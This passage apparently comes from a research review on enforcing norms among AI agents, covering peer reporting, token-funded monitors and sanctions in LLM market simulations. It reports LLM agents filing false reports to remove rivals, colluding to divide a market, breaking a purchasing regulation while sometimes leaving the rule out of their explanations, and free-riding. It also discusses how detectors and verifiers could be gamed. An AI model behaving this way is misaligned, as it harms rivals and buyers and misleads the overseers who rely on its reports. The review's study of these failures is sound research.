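Galan and Izquierdo found that a stronger temptation to break a norm can help preserve it. When they raised the gain from a violation from 3 to 10, the norm held in almost all runs, because more frequent violations gave agents more chances to catch those who let violations go unpunished. The norm collapsed quickly when they made the penalty for failing to punish ten times milder, which they think is more realistic. People grumble at a colleague who comes late to a meeting, but seldom at those who don't complain about it. In Axelrod's version, an agent could gain at most 3 in a round by breaking the norm but lose up to 3,078 by ignoring others' violations.

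### Where does the chain of punishers end?

The metanorm only moves the enforcement problem up a level. If C has to punish B for not punishing A, somebody has to punish C if C fails to punish B, and each further level places a burden on whoever must do the punishing.

Axelrod cut the chain short by giving each agent a single trait for both kinds of punishment, so an agent that punished violators was equally ready to punish non-punishers. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last without this link, since agents that obeyed it and left the enforcing to others would do better. *The evolution of metanorms* (2009), another replication, generally supported Axelrod's results but found no need to link the two kinds of punishment. This disagreement matters less than the model's fragility, because both replications study one small game, and Galan and Izquierdo could reverse its outcome by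 changing how the program selects successful agents. A designer can't count on such a link in an open system, because each owner decides separately whether its agent will punish violators and whether it will punish non-punishers.

The chain can also end at a program that cannot choose whether to act, like the software in Fornara and Colombetti's auction that announces the next price when the auctioneer fails to. This requires a platform that everyone trusts to run the program. Without one, the designer has to find a form of enforcement that agents would choose for their own benefit.

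### Enforcement by agents that know only their own dealings

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that self-interested agents can enforce cooperation in a community whose members keep changing partners. In one of his results, each agent knows only what has happened to it.

The mechanism works like a contagion. Suppose 1,000 traders meet in random pairs, and A cheats B. From then on, A and B cheat every partner they meet, and so does every trader who is cheated. The number of cheaters roughly doubles each round at first, and after about a dozen rounds nearly everyone cheats. An agent that cares enough about its future income will not be the first to cheat.

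This removes much of the second-order dilemma. B loses nothing on the deal in which it retaliates, since cheating has a higher payoff than cooperating in a single deal. B might still want to cooperate to slow the collapse, so the payoffs have to make retaliation the better choice once cheating has begun. A also can't escape by taking a new name, because nobody was keeping track of names.

But the punishment falls almost entirely on agents that did nothing wrong, and a single mistake can set it off. *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* points out that classic models such as Kandori's exclude noise altogether. One remedy is for a cheated agent to retaliate only with a certain probability, so that an isolated mistake often triggers no retaliation. Even so, the community does worse as mistakes become more common or cheating more profitable. In an open market, some agents will also probably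 cheat whatever the consequences, and if cooperation is going to collapse anyway, the threat of collapse deters nobody.

The best-known results concern the prisoner's dilemma, in which both partners face the same choice, but buyers and sellers usually face different ones. Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, extend community enforcement to many other games by adding an initial period in which one side builds trust by not cheating, even though it would gain from cheating in the short run. The victim still has to notice that it was cheated. For example, B will notice a badly cleaned file but may never learn that A sold a copy.

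Kandori's other main result allows a more targeted response. If every agent carries a label, such as "in good standing", that the community revises systematically, the community can sustain any outcome that benefits everyone. Traders could then refuse to deal with A and carry on as usual with everybody else. But to revise A's label, the community needs to know what happened between A and B, so somebody has to check and somebody has to report the result truthfully.

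### Paying monitors in tokens

Alechina and colleagues give agents an incentive to monitor. On the website they describe, monitors check posts before they appear. Agents pay tokens to post and can earn tokens by finding posts that break a norm. Posting fees, rather than fines, fund the monitoring.

Suppose that 20 per cent of posts break the norm by accident. Each round goes like this:

1. The system picks an agent at random to submit a post. The agent pays one token, which goes to another agent chosen at random from those with room for more.
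2. The agent asks for volunteers to check the post. Every agent whose holdings are below a certain threshold, say five tokens, volunteers, and the system picks one of them at random.
3. If the post complies with the norm, it appears. If it doesn't, the system discards it, and a randomly chosen agent that has at least five tokens pays the monitor five.

A monitor earns five tokens in one check out of five, an average of one token per check, which is the price of a post. Tokens have value only because an agent needs one to post. A successful post is worth 1 to its author, and the effort of a check reduces the monitor's payoff by less than 1.

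If tokens only pass between agents, the total stays the same. A central bank that collected the fees and paid the rewards would be simpler, but a run of bad luck among monitors would take tokens out of circulation, and a run of good luck would add too many. The total matters because agents with too few tokens often can't post, and agents with plenty don't bother to check. Posting becomes easier as the average holding rises, up to a critical point at which nobody needs to earn more and monitoring stops.

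### Why agents volunteer

An agent can skip volunteering for checks when it has many tokens, but it should volunteer when it has few, because otherwise it may have none left when its turn to post comes. If many other agents are volunteering, it may wait a long time for a check, so it should keep more tokens in reserve.

Alechina and colleagues show that agents can predict this competition. Every transfer of tokens is as likely as the reverse transfer, so all allocations of tokens among the agents are equally likely in the long run. In a large system, almost all of these allocations have nearly the same share of agents below the threshold. An agent therefore knows roughly how many rivals it will face and can work out its own best threshold.

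An agent's best threshold rises with the threshold that others use. If agents are patient enough, there is a threshold above zero that is each agent's best choice when everyone else uses it. Once all agents use it, none can gain more than a negligible amount by switching, so it is an *equilibrium*. A threshold of zero is also an equilibrium, in which nobody volunteers and everybody posts unchecked. Alechina and colleagues suggest that the system publish the equilibrium with monitoring and ask agents to follow it.

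### When violations vanish and when they only become rare

If all violations are accidents, the scheme can achieve perfect enforcement. Volunteers check every post, and none that breaks the norm appears. (Alechina and colleagues assume that a check always finds the fault.)

If agents break the norm on purpose, perfect enforcement can't be an equilibrium. If monitors caught every forbidden post, nobody would submit one, and monitors would never earn a reward. They would then approve posts without reading them to save effort, so agents would again benefit from submitting forbidden ones.

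The designer can still make violations as rare as it likes. In the earlier example, a forbidden post was worth 2 to its author and an honest post was worth 1, and checking half of all posts made the two equally attractive. The system chooses which posts to check only after agents have submitted them. If the designer accepts that 5 per cent of submissions will be forbidden, a monitor earns 20 tokens for each one it finds, which again averages one token per check.

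Authors who are indifferent might submit any number of forbidden posts, so the system adjusts the share it checks:

```
share checked = 1 − target rate / (observed rate × value of a forbidden post)
```

If 10 per cent of submissions are forbidden, the share rises to 1 − 0.05 / (0.10 × 2), or 75 per cent, and agents no longer gain by breaking the norm. If only 4 per cent are forbidden, the share falls to 37.5 per cent, and they gain a little. Alechina and colleagues call it perverse that the system needs some violations, but without them it would have no monitors. The metanorm failed for a similar reason. A designer could perhaps plant harmless test violations for monitors to find, if the monitors couldn't tell them from real ones.

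### How well the token scheme holds up

Alechina and colleagues simulated the circulation of tokens with a threshold of five, two tokens per agent on average, and 20 per cent of posts accidentally breaking the norms. With 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens stayed very close to the predicted one over a million rounds. With 100 agents it strayed up to ten times as far, which they consider tolerable. Even when it started as unequal as possible, the distribution came close to the prediction after about five rounds per agent. When five agents paid one token each for a finding, instead of one agent paying all five, the distribution was also stable, but more agents had no tokens. All the simulated agents followed the threshold rule, so the simulations don't show whether real agents would choose to monitor.

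Newcomers start with no tokens and have to earn some by checking posts, unless an agent that posts happens to give them one. This removes the incentive for agents to spend their tokens, leave and come back under a new name. It also makes newcomers useful from the start, unlike rules that let others cheat them for a while.

Two agents might collude by having A submit a forbidden post on purpose so that its partner D finds it and collects 20 tokens. But the system picks both the monitor and the agent that pays at random, so the pair is as likely to pay the reward as to receive it. Agents can run the scheme without a central bank if each keeps a public record of how many tokens every agent holds. The system stops if any two records disagree, so nobody can profit from lying about them, but one malicious agent can halt the system. Alechina and colleagues propose to prevent this with *Byzantine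 agreement*, a set of techniques that let computers agree on a record even though some of them lie.

In the data-cleaning market, the token scheme could work for sellers' advertisements, which a monitor can check against the rules before anyone else sees them. It can't find leaks, because nobody submits a leak for inspection. It also relies on evidence that anybody can check almost instantly, because otherwise a monitor could invent violations and collect the same reward with less effort than finding real ones.

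### When rivals report one another

Accusations are harder to handle if they need a judgment. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested what happens when language-model agents that compete with one another can also report one another. They built three simulated environments:

| Environment | What an agent does each round | What it earns | Source of the norms |
|---|---|---|---|
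| Social media | advertises a product in a post | votes from 64 simulated users | Meta's advertising rules |
| Chatbots | answers the same request as one rival | a win if most of five simulated users prefer its answer | OpenAI's usage policies and terms |
| Fishing | takes up to 100 fish from a lake that starts with 3,000 | the fish it catches | a United Nations code for responsible fishing |

Half the agents in each simulation were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made bad agents in two ways. They *finetuned* some, meaning they trained an existing model further, on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. They gave others increasingly explicit hostile instructions: to win at any cost, to look for ways to get rivals removed, or to file reports against rivals for that purpose. Each simulation ran for 15 rounds, and they repeated every setting eight times.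 Afterwards, a stronger language model judged which agents had actually broken the norms.

At first, any report permanently removed its target. The finetuned agents broke the norms more often than their good counterparts, despite instructions to comply. In the social media and chatbot environments, they also filed a much higher share of false reports, and the good agents were removed nearly as fast as the bad ones. Some of the finetuned agents wrote down their motive, including one that planned to report sellers of similar products "to eliminate competition".

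The instructions may have slightly encouraged agents to abuse reports in the chatbot environment. Early trials had produced few reports, so Ye and Steinhardt reminded all agents, good and bad, to consider their place on the leaderboard and whether to report their last opponent. The social media agents got no reminder and still abused reports. A second model family, GPT-OSS, behaved similarly after the same finetuning.

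### Why reports were mostly accurate in fishing

In the fishing environment, the finetuned bad agents filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt explain this by self-interest. A fishing agent loses most to whoever overfishes, since that shrinks the stock for everybody, so it has a selfish reason to report the agents that actually break the norm. A social media agent, by contrast, gains from the removal of any competitor, because an honest advertiser takes as many votes as a dishonest one.

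The difference might also come partly from chance, as a careless accuser is right more often where more agents are guilty. In the transcripts Ye and Steinhardt used to test their judge, the judge found violations by 55 per cent of the fishing agents but only 31 per cent of the social media agents. However, false reports were a problem among the chatbots, where the figure was 56 per cent, so the share of guilty agents can't be the whole explanation. Harvests are also public numbers, which makes overfishing easier to recognise than a misleading advertisement.

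Self-interest did not keep reports accurate when agents were given hostile instructions. Fishing agents told to win at any cost filed far more false reports than the finetuned ones, and most of the agents were gone within three rounds.

The fishing result suggests asking who loses from a violation in the marketplace. Clients have good reason to report the right seller for a leak, because accusing an honest one leaves their data exposed. A rival seller, however, gains from seller A's removal whether or not A did anything wrong.

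### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms:

- *Naive* removes every agent that anyone reports.
- *Checked* has a small language model, the verifier, examine each report and removes the target only if the verifier finds a clear violation.
- *Backfire* works like Checked but removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report.
- *RepVote* gives each reporter a reputation based on its past reports. Reports add to the target's suspicion score in proportion to the reporter's reputation, and the verifier examines the case only once the score reaches a threshold.
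- *EscRepVote* works like RepVote, but each further false report costs the reporter more.

Their main measure compares how quickly a mechanism removes violators with how quickly it removes compliant agents. Random removal scores 1, and higher is better. The best score in each row is in bold:

| Environment and type of bad agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
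| Social media, finetuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Social media, told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Social media, given a hint | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Social media, told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, finetuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
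| Chatbots, given a hint | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing, finetuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishing, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| Fishing, given a hint | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing, told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

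Naive did worse than random removal in five of the twelve settings. EscRepVote was the best all-round mechanism, coming first or second in eleven settings and never scoring below 1.77. In eight settings it also used less of the verifier's time than Checked.

EscRepVote loses most clearly to Backfire when bad agents file false reports on a large scale. With chatbots told to abuse reports, EscRepVote scored 1.83 and Backfire 6.83. Under Backfire, every false report can get its author removed, whereas under EscRepVote it only weakens the author's later reports, and the author stays until somebody else reports it successfully. But Backfire also removes good agents that make an honest mistake or whose accurate report the verifier wrongly rejects. With finetuned chatbots, Backfire scored 0.72, the lowest result in the table. An operator that knows its members will abuse the system should choose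 Backfire, but one that doesn't know, as is usual in an open system, has more reason to choose EscRepVote.

Small differences in the table mean little. EscRepVote scored 2.76 for finetuned social media agents in the table, but 3.40 in a separate test with the same settings and four repetitions. Its third place for social media agents told to win, only 0.13 behind the best score, is therefore little evidence that it performs worse than the top two.

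### How false reports lower a reputation

Both reputation mechanisms start from the share of an agent's reports that the verifier has accepted. If *v* is the number of valid reports and *f* the number of false ones, the reputation is:

```
reputation = (α + v) / (α + β + v + penalty)

symmetric:   penalty = f
asymmetric:  penalty = k × f
escalating:  penalty = k × (1 + 2 + ... + f)
```

Ye and Steinhardt set α to 2 and β to 1, as if every newcomer had already filed two valid reports and one false one. A newcomer's reputation therefore starts at 2/3 (0.67), which is also the suspicion score at which the verifier steps in. RepVote uses the symmetric penalty and EscRepVote uses the escalating one, with *k* equal to 3.

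Suppose that seller C has filed 8 valid reports and 4 false ones:

| Updating | Penalty | C's reputation | Reporters like C needed to trigger a check | Valid reports C would need to reach 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 4 | 10/15 = 0.67 | one | 8 |
| Asymmetric | 3 × 4 = 12 | 10/23 = 0.43 | two | 24 |
| Escalating | 3 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 30 | 10/41 = 0.24 | three | 60 |

Under symmetric updating, C has as much influence as a newcomer even though a third of its reports were false. It can maintain that influence indefinitely by filing two valid reports for every false one, which Ye and Steinhardt call *reputation laundering*. The asymmetric penalty makes laundering harder because C then needs six valid reports for each false one, but that number stays fixed. Under the escalating penalty, the number keeps rising. Without dropping below 0.67, C could make 100 false reports out of 300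 under symmetric updating, 42 under asymmetric updating, and 9 under escalating penalties.

### Honest mistakes

Ye and Steinhardt prove that under escalating penalties, the reputation of any agent that files a constant share of false reports eventually falls to zero. They present this as a defence against laundering, but the result applies equally to an honest agent that is occasionally wrong.

Suppose that 95 per cent of B's reports are valid. After 100 reports, B has made five mistakes and its reputation is 0.68. After 120, it has made six and its reputation is 0.64, so B can no longer trigger a check by itself. After 400, its reputation is 0.38, well below a newcomer's. The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, too few for this to matter much, but a market may run for years. An operator could stop counting old mistakes, or base the penalty on the share of recent reports that were false.

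Newcomers are a weak point for the same reason. An agent with a ruined reputation would do better to return under a new name and start again with a reputation of 0.67. Agents could not return in the simulations, but an open market would need one of the defences against whitewashing or would have to give newcomers less influence at the start. Alechina and colleagues make newcomers earn their first tokens, and an operator could similarly require a newcomer to have some reports confirmed before its reports can trigger a check.

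### The verifier is still a central authority

Peers supply the reports in Ye and Steinhardt's mechanisms, but a single verifier decides who is guilty in all of them except Naive. Reputation only determines which reports the verifier examines. The verifier is a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, because a larger one would be too expensive to run on every report. Its input is the target's visible actions from the last three rounds and the reporter's stated reason.

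When the verifier wrongly rejects a true report, the violator stays and the honest reporter loses reputation. An accuser could also word its reason to mislead the verifier. Ye and Steinhardt did not test such attacks, and their mathematical analysis leaves out the verifier's errors, coordinated reporters, and agents that adapt to their current reputation. Agents in a system without any trusted party would also have to agree on who runs the verifier. The token scheme avoids this problem only because its evidence is easy to check.

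Their populations are simpler than a real market's, because every agent is either good or bad, and half are bad. Most real sellers are probably somewhere in between. They might be careful with client data but exaggerate a rival's faults. If only one seller in fifty broke the norm, as in the earlier example of flagged jobs, the same verifier would remove many more honest agents for each violator. The only sanction is permanent removal, which is harsh when the verdict comes from such a small model. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that a temporary suspension or reduced visibility would make mistakes less harmful, but would also deter less.

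Many violations also go unreported because reporting is voluntary. Ye and Steinhardt propose that every few rounds, each agent should have to review another agent, chosen at random, to stay on the platform. All agents would then share the work of watching. Random assignment would also make false reports less useful, because C could no longer choose to accuse its closest competitor. C might still lie when assigned a rival, so the platform could exclude sellers that compete for the reviewer's clients from the draw, or assign two reviewers who don't know about each other.

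## Do sanctions change how AI agents behave?

The only sanction in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations was permanent removal, so the results can't show whether an agent that stays would behave better after a penalty. If the operator of the data-cleaning market started fining sellers for leaks and reports of leaks fell by half, sellers might be leaking less, or they might have switched to unmonitored routes. Even if they were leaking less, they might start again once the fines stopped. Researchers can't distinguish these outcomes if they count only the leaks their own monitor detects while the sanctions are in force.

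### Two firms that can divide a market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, whose written ban failed to stop collusion, tested sanctions in a *Cournot market*. In such a market, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Language models ran two firms that sold the same two products, X and Y. The experiment replicates a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which the price of each product was:

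```
price = 100 − total output / 2
```

One firm could make product X for 40 a unit and product Y for 50, and the other had the reverse costs. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, both products sell for about 63, and each firm earns 1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, both prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 1,800. This form of collusion is called *market division*. The firms in the 2024 study could see past quantities and prices but could not send each other messages, and they still gradually divided the market.

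Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes. In the regime without governance, they prompted each firm to maximise its long-run profit. In the regime with a written prohibition, they also banned coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production to raise prices. They warned the firms that somebody might be monitoring them, but never imposed a penalty.

Under the third regime, a public rulebook listed the norms in ABDICO form, along with every permitted sanction. One program checked the firms' output for signs of collusion, and a second applied the sanctions and logged each step. Neither program changed the quantities that active firms chose. A firm that kept showing signs of collusion moved up a ladder:

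1. A *warning* put the firm publicly under review but cost it nothing.
2. A *fine* took 35 per cent of the firm's profit for the round, rising to 75 and then 100 per cent if the signs persisted, with a minimum of 200 dollars.
3. A *suspension* stopped the firm from producing for a fixed period, for example five rounds.

Warnings and suspensions also expired, and a firm could earn a credit with two clean rounds and use it to lower its fine by one level. In the market described above, a firm earns 1,800 by dividing the market, only 356 more than by competing. Even the lowest fine takes 630 from that firm, so dividing the market stops being worthwhile if it has to pay the fine in more than about 57 per cent of rounds.

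### What happened under each regime

The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same model ran both firms in three configurations, and different models competed in the other three. Each configuration ran 15 times under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime. Each run received a score from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), and none scored 0.

| Regime | Mild (1) | Moderate (2) | Strong (3) | Severe (4) | Mean tier |
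|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | 11.1% | 17.8% | 21.1% | 50.0% | 3.10 |
| Written prohibition | 11.1% | 20.0% | 24.4% | 44.4% | 3.02 |
| Published rules with sanctions | 47.8% | 27.8% | 18.9% | 5.6% | 1.82 |

Sanctions lowered the mean tier in all six configurations, to between 1.53 and 2.07. Runs with the same models resemble one another, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also ran a test that treats each configuration as a single observation. Its p-value was 0.031, the lowest this test can produce with six configurations.

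Under the written prohibition, collusion fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast ran both firms, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini did. Grok-4 Fast seems to have responded to the ban, but the average does not show that the two models changed in opposite directions.

### Did the fines or the notices do the work?

In every round, each firm under the third regime also received a new notice listing its status, any penalties, the other firm's status and instructions for recovery, which included the advice to "diversify across commodities". A firm that followed this advice would stop dividing the market even if it ignored the fines. The written prohibition also banned specialising, but its text never changed and included an instruction for each firm to choose the quantities that maximised its own profit.

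The sanctions regime therefore added fines, regular feedback and practical advice together. Separating their effects would have required a group of firms that received the notices without the fines, and ideally another that paid fines without receiving notices. The researchers report neither group, and they don't give results for the smaller tests they mention, which varied features such as the prominence of the fines.

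According to the enforcement log, the programs issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and took action in 81 of the 90 runs. The first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. Notices alone clearly didn't keep most firms compliant from the start, but the log can't show whether firms then changed their behavior because they had lost money or because the notice explained what to change.

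A fine is also harder to separate from a notice when the agent is a language model rather than a person. The model learns about a fine only from text in a later prompt, so every fine it knows about is also a message. The wording is therefore especially important, as Andrighetto and Villatoro's older simulations of punishment with a message would suggest. The safest reading of the Cournot result is that the measures together worked better than a static ban.

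### When mentioning a fine makes things worse

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested the effect of the message alone, without an actual financial penalty. They had twelve language models act as Penny, a purchasing assistant in a company's chat system. An employee asked for toner cartridges, and Penny had to choose from five suppliers. An environmental regulation covered the purchase, but the cheapest supplier with the required certificate charged 5,200 dollars, while the cheapest without one charged 2,800 and delivered sooner. Each model received each version of the prompt 25 times.

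In one version, the prompt mentioned the regulation in neutral terms. In another, it added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was 2,400 dollars. This should have made compliance slightly more attractive, since a small chance of a fine is still worse than no fine. But compliance fell in half of the models, including these five:

| Model | No fine mentioned | Small, unlikely fine |
|---|---|---|
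| Kimi K2.5 | 93% | 40% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 81% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71% | 20% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 60% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40% | 10% |

Okamoto and colleagues compare this with the day-care centres in Haifa, where more parents came late after a small fine was introduced. They argue that stating a penalty turns a prohibition into a calculation of costs and benefits. The explanation based on information also fits, because a prompt that mentions no penalty leaves open the possibility of a large one, which stating a small and unlikely fine rules out.

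The effect didn't appear in every model, although the paper's introduction claims it did. When the prompt stated firmly that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers, five of the twelve models complied every time, with or without the small fine. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent with the small fine, but returned to 100 per cent when the fine was large and an audit likely. With only 25 attempts per version, small differences between models may be due to chance.

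News about another company had a stronger effect than the threat of a fine alone. When the prompt combined the small fine with a report that a peer company had been caught and fined, Grok's compliance rose from 8 to 92 per cent and Gemini's from 12 to 80. (Gemini's starting figure differs slightly from the one in the table because it comes from a separate set of attempts.) News that a peer had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but clearly in only two models. The Cournot notices showed each firm its rival's penalties, so these may have added to the effect of the firm's own penalties.

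Penny never paid a fine, so these results show only how models respond to the threat of one. They also show that a written rule can work without sanctions, since ten of the twelve models complied every time with a firmly worded rule when the prompt mentioned no fine and applied no other pressure. The written ban may have done so poorly in the Cournot market partly because it is harder for an agent to judge whether its output amounts to market division than to check for a certificate.

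Even so, a threat of sanctions is only one of many influences on how agents behave. When an employee stressed an urgent deadline and the prompt mentioned the neutral rule and the small fine, no model complied more than 9 per cent of the time.

### Less collusion, or a better score?

The Cournot study's detector and its measure of success both use two signals. One is the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares for a product, which is 0.5 if two firms sell equal amounts and 1 if one firm sells everything. The other is the *coefficient of variation* (CV), which here measures how unevenly a firm divides its output between the two products. The detector checked for high values of both, and for firms that changed output together or kept it suspiciously similar. The collusion tier depends only on how far the HHI and the CV exceed their values under competition.

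To get relief from its penalties, a firm had to help bring the HHI down to 0.65 or below. The HHI would be about 0.54 in this market under competition, and a run counts as strong collusion on that signal alone only if its HHI reaches about 0.81. Meeting the condition for relief therefore also improved the score. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had chosen the details of the fines and credits by discarding versions that didn't reduce severe tiers. They then collected new data with the final version, which makes a lucky result less likely but doesn't rule out that the scheme merely suits the measure.

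The overlap matters less if market division is itself the violation. Both firms' quantities were public, so neither could specialise in secret, and the fall in specialisation was real. It matters more if the aim is to protect buyers, because firms can raise prices without specialising:

| | Competing | Dividing the market | Restricting output of both products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's output of its cheaper product | 47 | 60 | 35 |
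| Each firm's output of the other product | 27 | 0 | 25 |
| Price | 63 | 70 | 70 |
| Each firm's profit per round | 1,444 | 1,800 | 1,550 |
| HHI | 0.54 | 1 | 0.51 |
| CV | 0.27 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Collusion tier | 0 | 4 | 0 |

In the last column, buyers pay as much as they would in a divided market, yet the run scores 0. The detector might detect the similarity between the firms' outputs, but that would not change the tier. No run scored 0, so the firms can't have done exactly this for a whole run, but the published results don't include the prices needed to rule out milder versions.

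The sanctions clearly reduced market division, but it is uncertain whether buyers gained anything. The two firms' average combined profit fell from 79,829 without governance to 66,815 with sanctions, partly because of the sanctions themselves. The study also reports a "profit excess" over competition, but its values match what one gets by dividing the profit of a whole run by the competitive profit of a single round and then subtracting one. Two competing firms would together earn 2,889 a round, so they would earn 79,829 in about 28 rounds. If the runs lasted longer than that, as the 30 rounds of history in the prompts suggest, even the ungoverned firms earned less than competing firms would have. They may have divided the market but produced so much that buyers paid no more than they would have under competition.

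Agents with private channels could greatly widen the gap between detected and actual violations. Okamoto and colleagues had a second model read the explanations that came with 6,743 rule-breaking recommendations. In 96 per cent of them, the assistant mentioned the regulation it was breaking. The other 4 per cent recommended an uncertified supplier without mentioning the rule. Across models, that share ranged from 1.6 to 7.4 per cent, and two of the models that complied most often had the highest shares. Sellers' explanations would therefore give an operator a poor basis for comparing sellers.

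### Will agents choose to live under sanctions?

The Cournot firms had no say in whether sanctions applied to them. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let language models choose. They used a *public goods game*, in which everybody benefits from a shared pot but each player does best by letting others fill it. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds:

1. Each agent joined either an institution with sanctions or one without.
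2. It received 20 tokens and decided how many to put in its institution's pot. The program multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the institution's members, whatever they had contributed.
3. Members of the sanctioning institution could spend up to 20 further tokens on one another. A token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and a token spent on punishment took three from its target.

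If every agent contributes everything, each ends the round with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributes. But in a group of seven, an agent that contributes all 20 of its tokens gets back only about 4.6 of them, a loss of 15.4. If each of the other six members spent one token to punish a free-rider, the free-rider would lose 18, and contributing would be the better choice. Punishment could therefore solve the problem using few tokens, if the members resolve the second-order dilemma of who spends them.

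The prompts explained the game without recommending any goal or norm. The agents could see one another's past choices, but their labels changed every round, so none of them could build a reputation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared ordinary models with *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. They counted an agent as a free-rider if it contributed five tokens or fewer.

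| Model | Average contribution | Choices of the sanctioning institution | Punishments per reward | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
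| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% |

The first four are ordinary models, and each contributed more than any reasoning model. When explaining their choices, agents in groups that became more cooperative referred far more often to the common good. Agents in groups that drifted towards defection more often mentioned free-riding or the game's equilibrium, in which nobody contributes. For example, o1-mini worked out that it would earn most by contributing nothing in an institution where nobody could punish it.

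This is weak evidence about reasoning models in general because all the reasoning models tested came from OpenAI, the experiments date from early 2025, and o1-preview and high-reasoning o3-mini had only one run each, while the others had five. Within o3-mini, average contributions rose with the amount of reasoning, although the highest setting also produced many free-riders.

The result is even weaker evidence about penalties. People in the 2006 experiment on which the game is based punished 1.66 times for every reward, while GPT-4o hardly punished at all. Rewards are also easy to exchange, because two agents that give each other a token both end up where they started. The agents also chose their own institution, so the cooperative models may simply have preferred the sanctioning one. Medium-reasoning o3-mini always joined the sanctioning institution but contributed only about half of its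 tokens. The experiment shows which models accept an institution that can punish them, but it does not show that punishment made them contribute.

Punishment didn't help in a later experiment that compared similar games with and without it. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents could pay to punish others after seeing what they had contributed, and contributions ended slightly lower than in games without punishment. This may be because, in models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, agents that contributed more received more punishment, which gives nobody a reason to contribute. The agents also showed little sign of retaliating in the next round. A program had to convert the agents' free-text decisions into numbers, which could have distorted some of them, according to the study.

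The Cournot sanctions didn't depend on such choices, because a program decided whom to penalise and always bore the cost. An operator that leaves punishment to its sellers first has to find out whether the sellers' agents will punish violators, and whether they will also punish non-violators.

### Penalties and blocked actions

The sanctions in these experiments reached the agents as text. *Reinforcement learners* are programs that improve by trial and error, so a penalty can directly change how they choose actions. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) tested such learners in 87,480 simulated runs of two tasks. In one task, agents requested shares of a limited resource, and taking too much broke a norm.

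His system keeps a log of events, checks for a sustained rise in violations, and estimates which agents caused it. It then responds mainly by subtracting a penalty from an agent's reward or by installing a *patch* that restricts the agent's actions so that they no longer break the norm. Compared with ordinary learners, the full system reduced the rate of executed violations in 96 per cent of 324 settings. The median reduction was 11.9 per cent.

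Alqithami concludes that local penalties are enough to steer the whole system, and he proves that they can limit violations if they cost a violator more than it gains. But his own tests of the separate parts, run on the resource task, point to the patch:

| Version of the system | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learners | 0.520 | 0.754 | 0.706 |
| Added penalties only | 0.520 | 0.754 | 0.708 |
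| Patch only | 0.411 | 0.627 | 0.630 |
| Full system | 0.411 | 0.626 | 0.634 |

The figures are rates of executed violations. The added penalties made almost no difference, while the patch did nearly as well as the full system. Ordinary learners already received a small penalty for each violation, so the comparison shows only that this additional penalty had almost no effect, and a larger one might have worked. The system needed to identify the right agents, because a version without that step did no better than ordinary learners.

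The patch is regimentation that starts after a violation. It stops an agent from carrying out a forbidden action, but the agent may still attempt it. Alqithami's software recorded both attempted and executed violations, but the published tables contain only executed ones, so readers can't tell from them whether the learners became less inclined to overreach. The advantage also shrank as the system grew. With 500 agents and no deliberate attackers, the reduction was only 1.5 per cent.

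Many sanctions proposed for language-model agents limit what an agent can do. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists measures such as closing an agent's communication channels, taking away its shared memory or tools, and excluding it from the network. These can protect other agents immediately, which may be all an operator needs. But if violations fall while an agent has no tools, the operator can't tell from that how the agent will behave when it gets them back.

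### Does compliance last once the sanctions stop?

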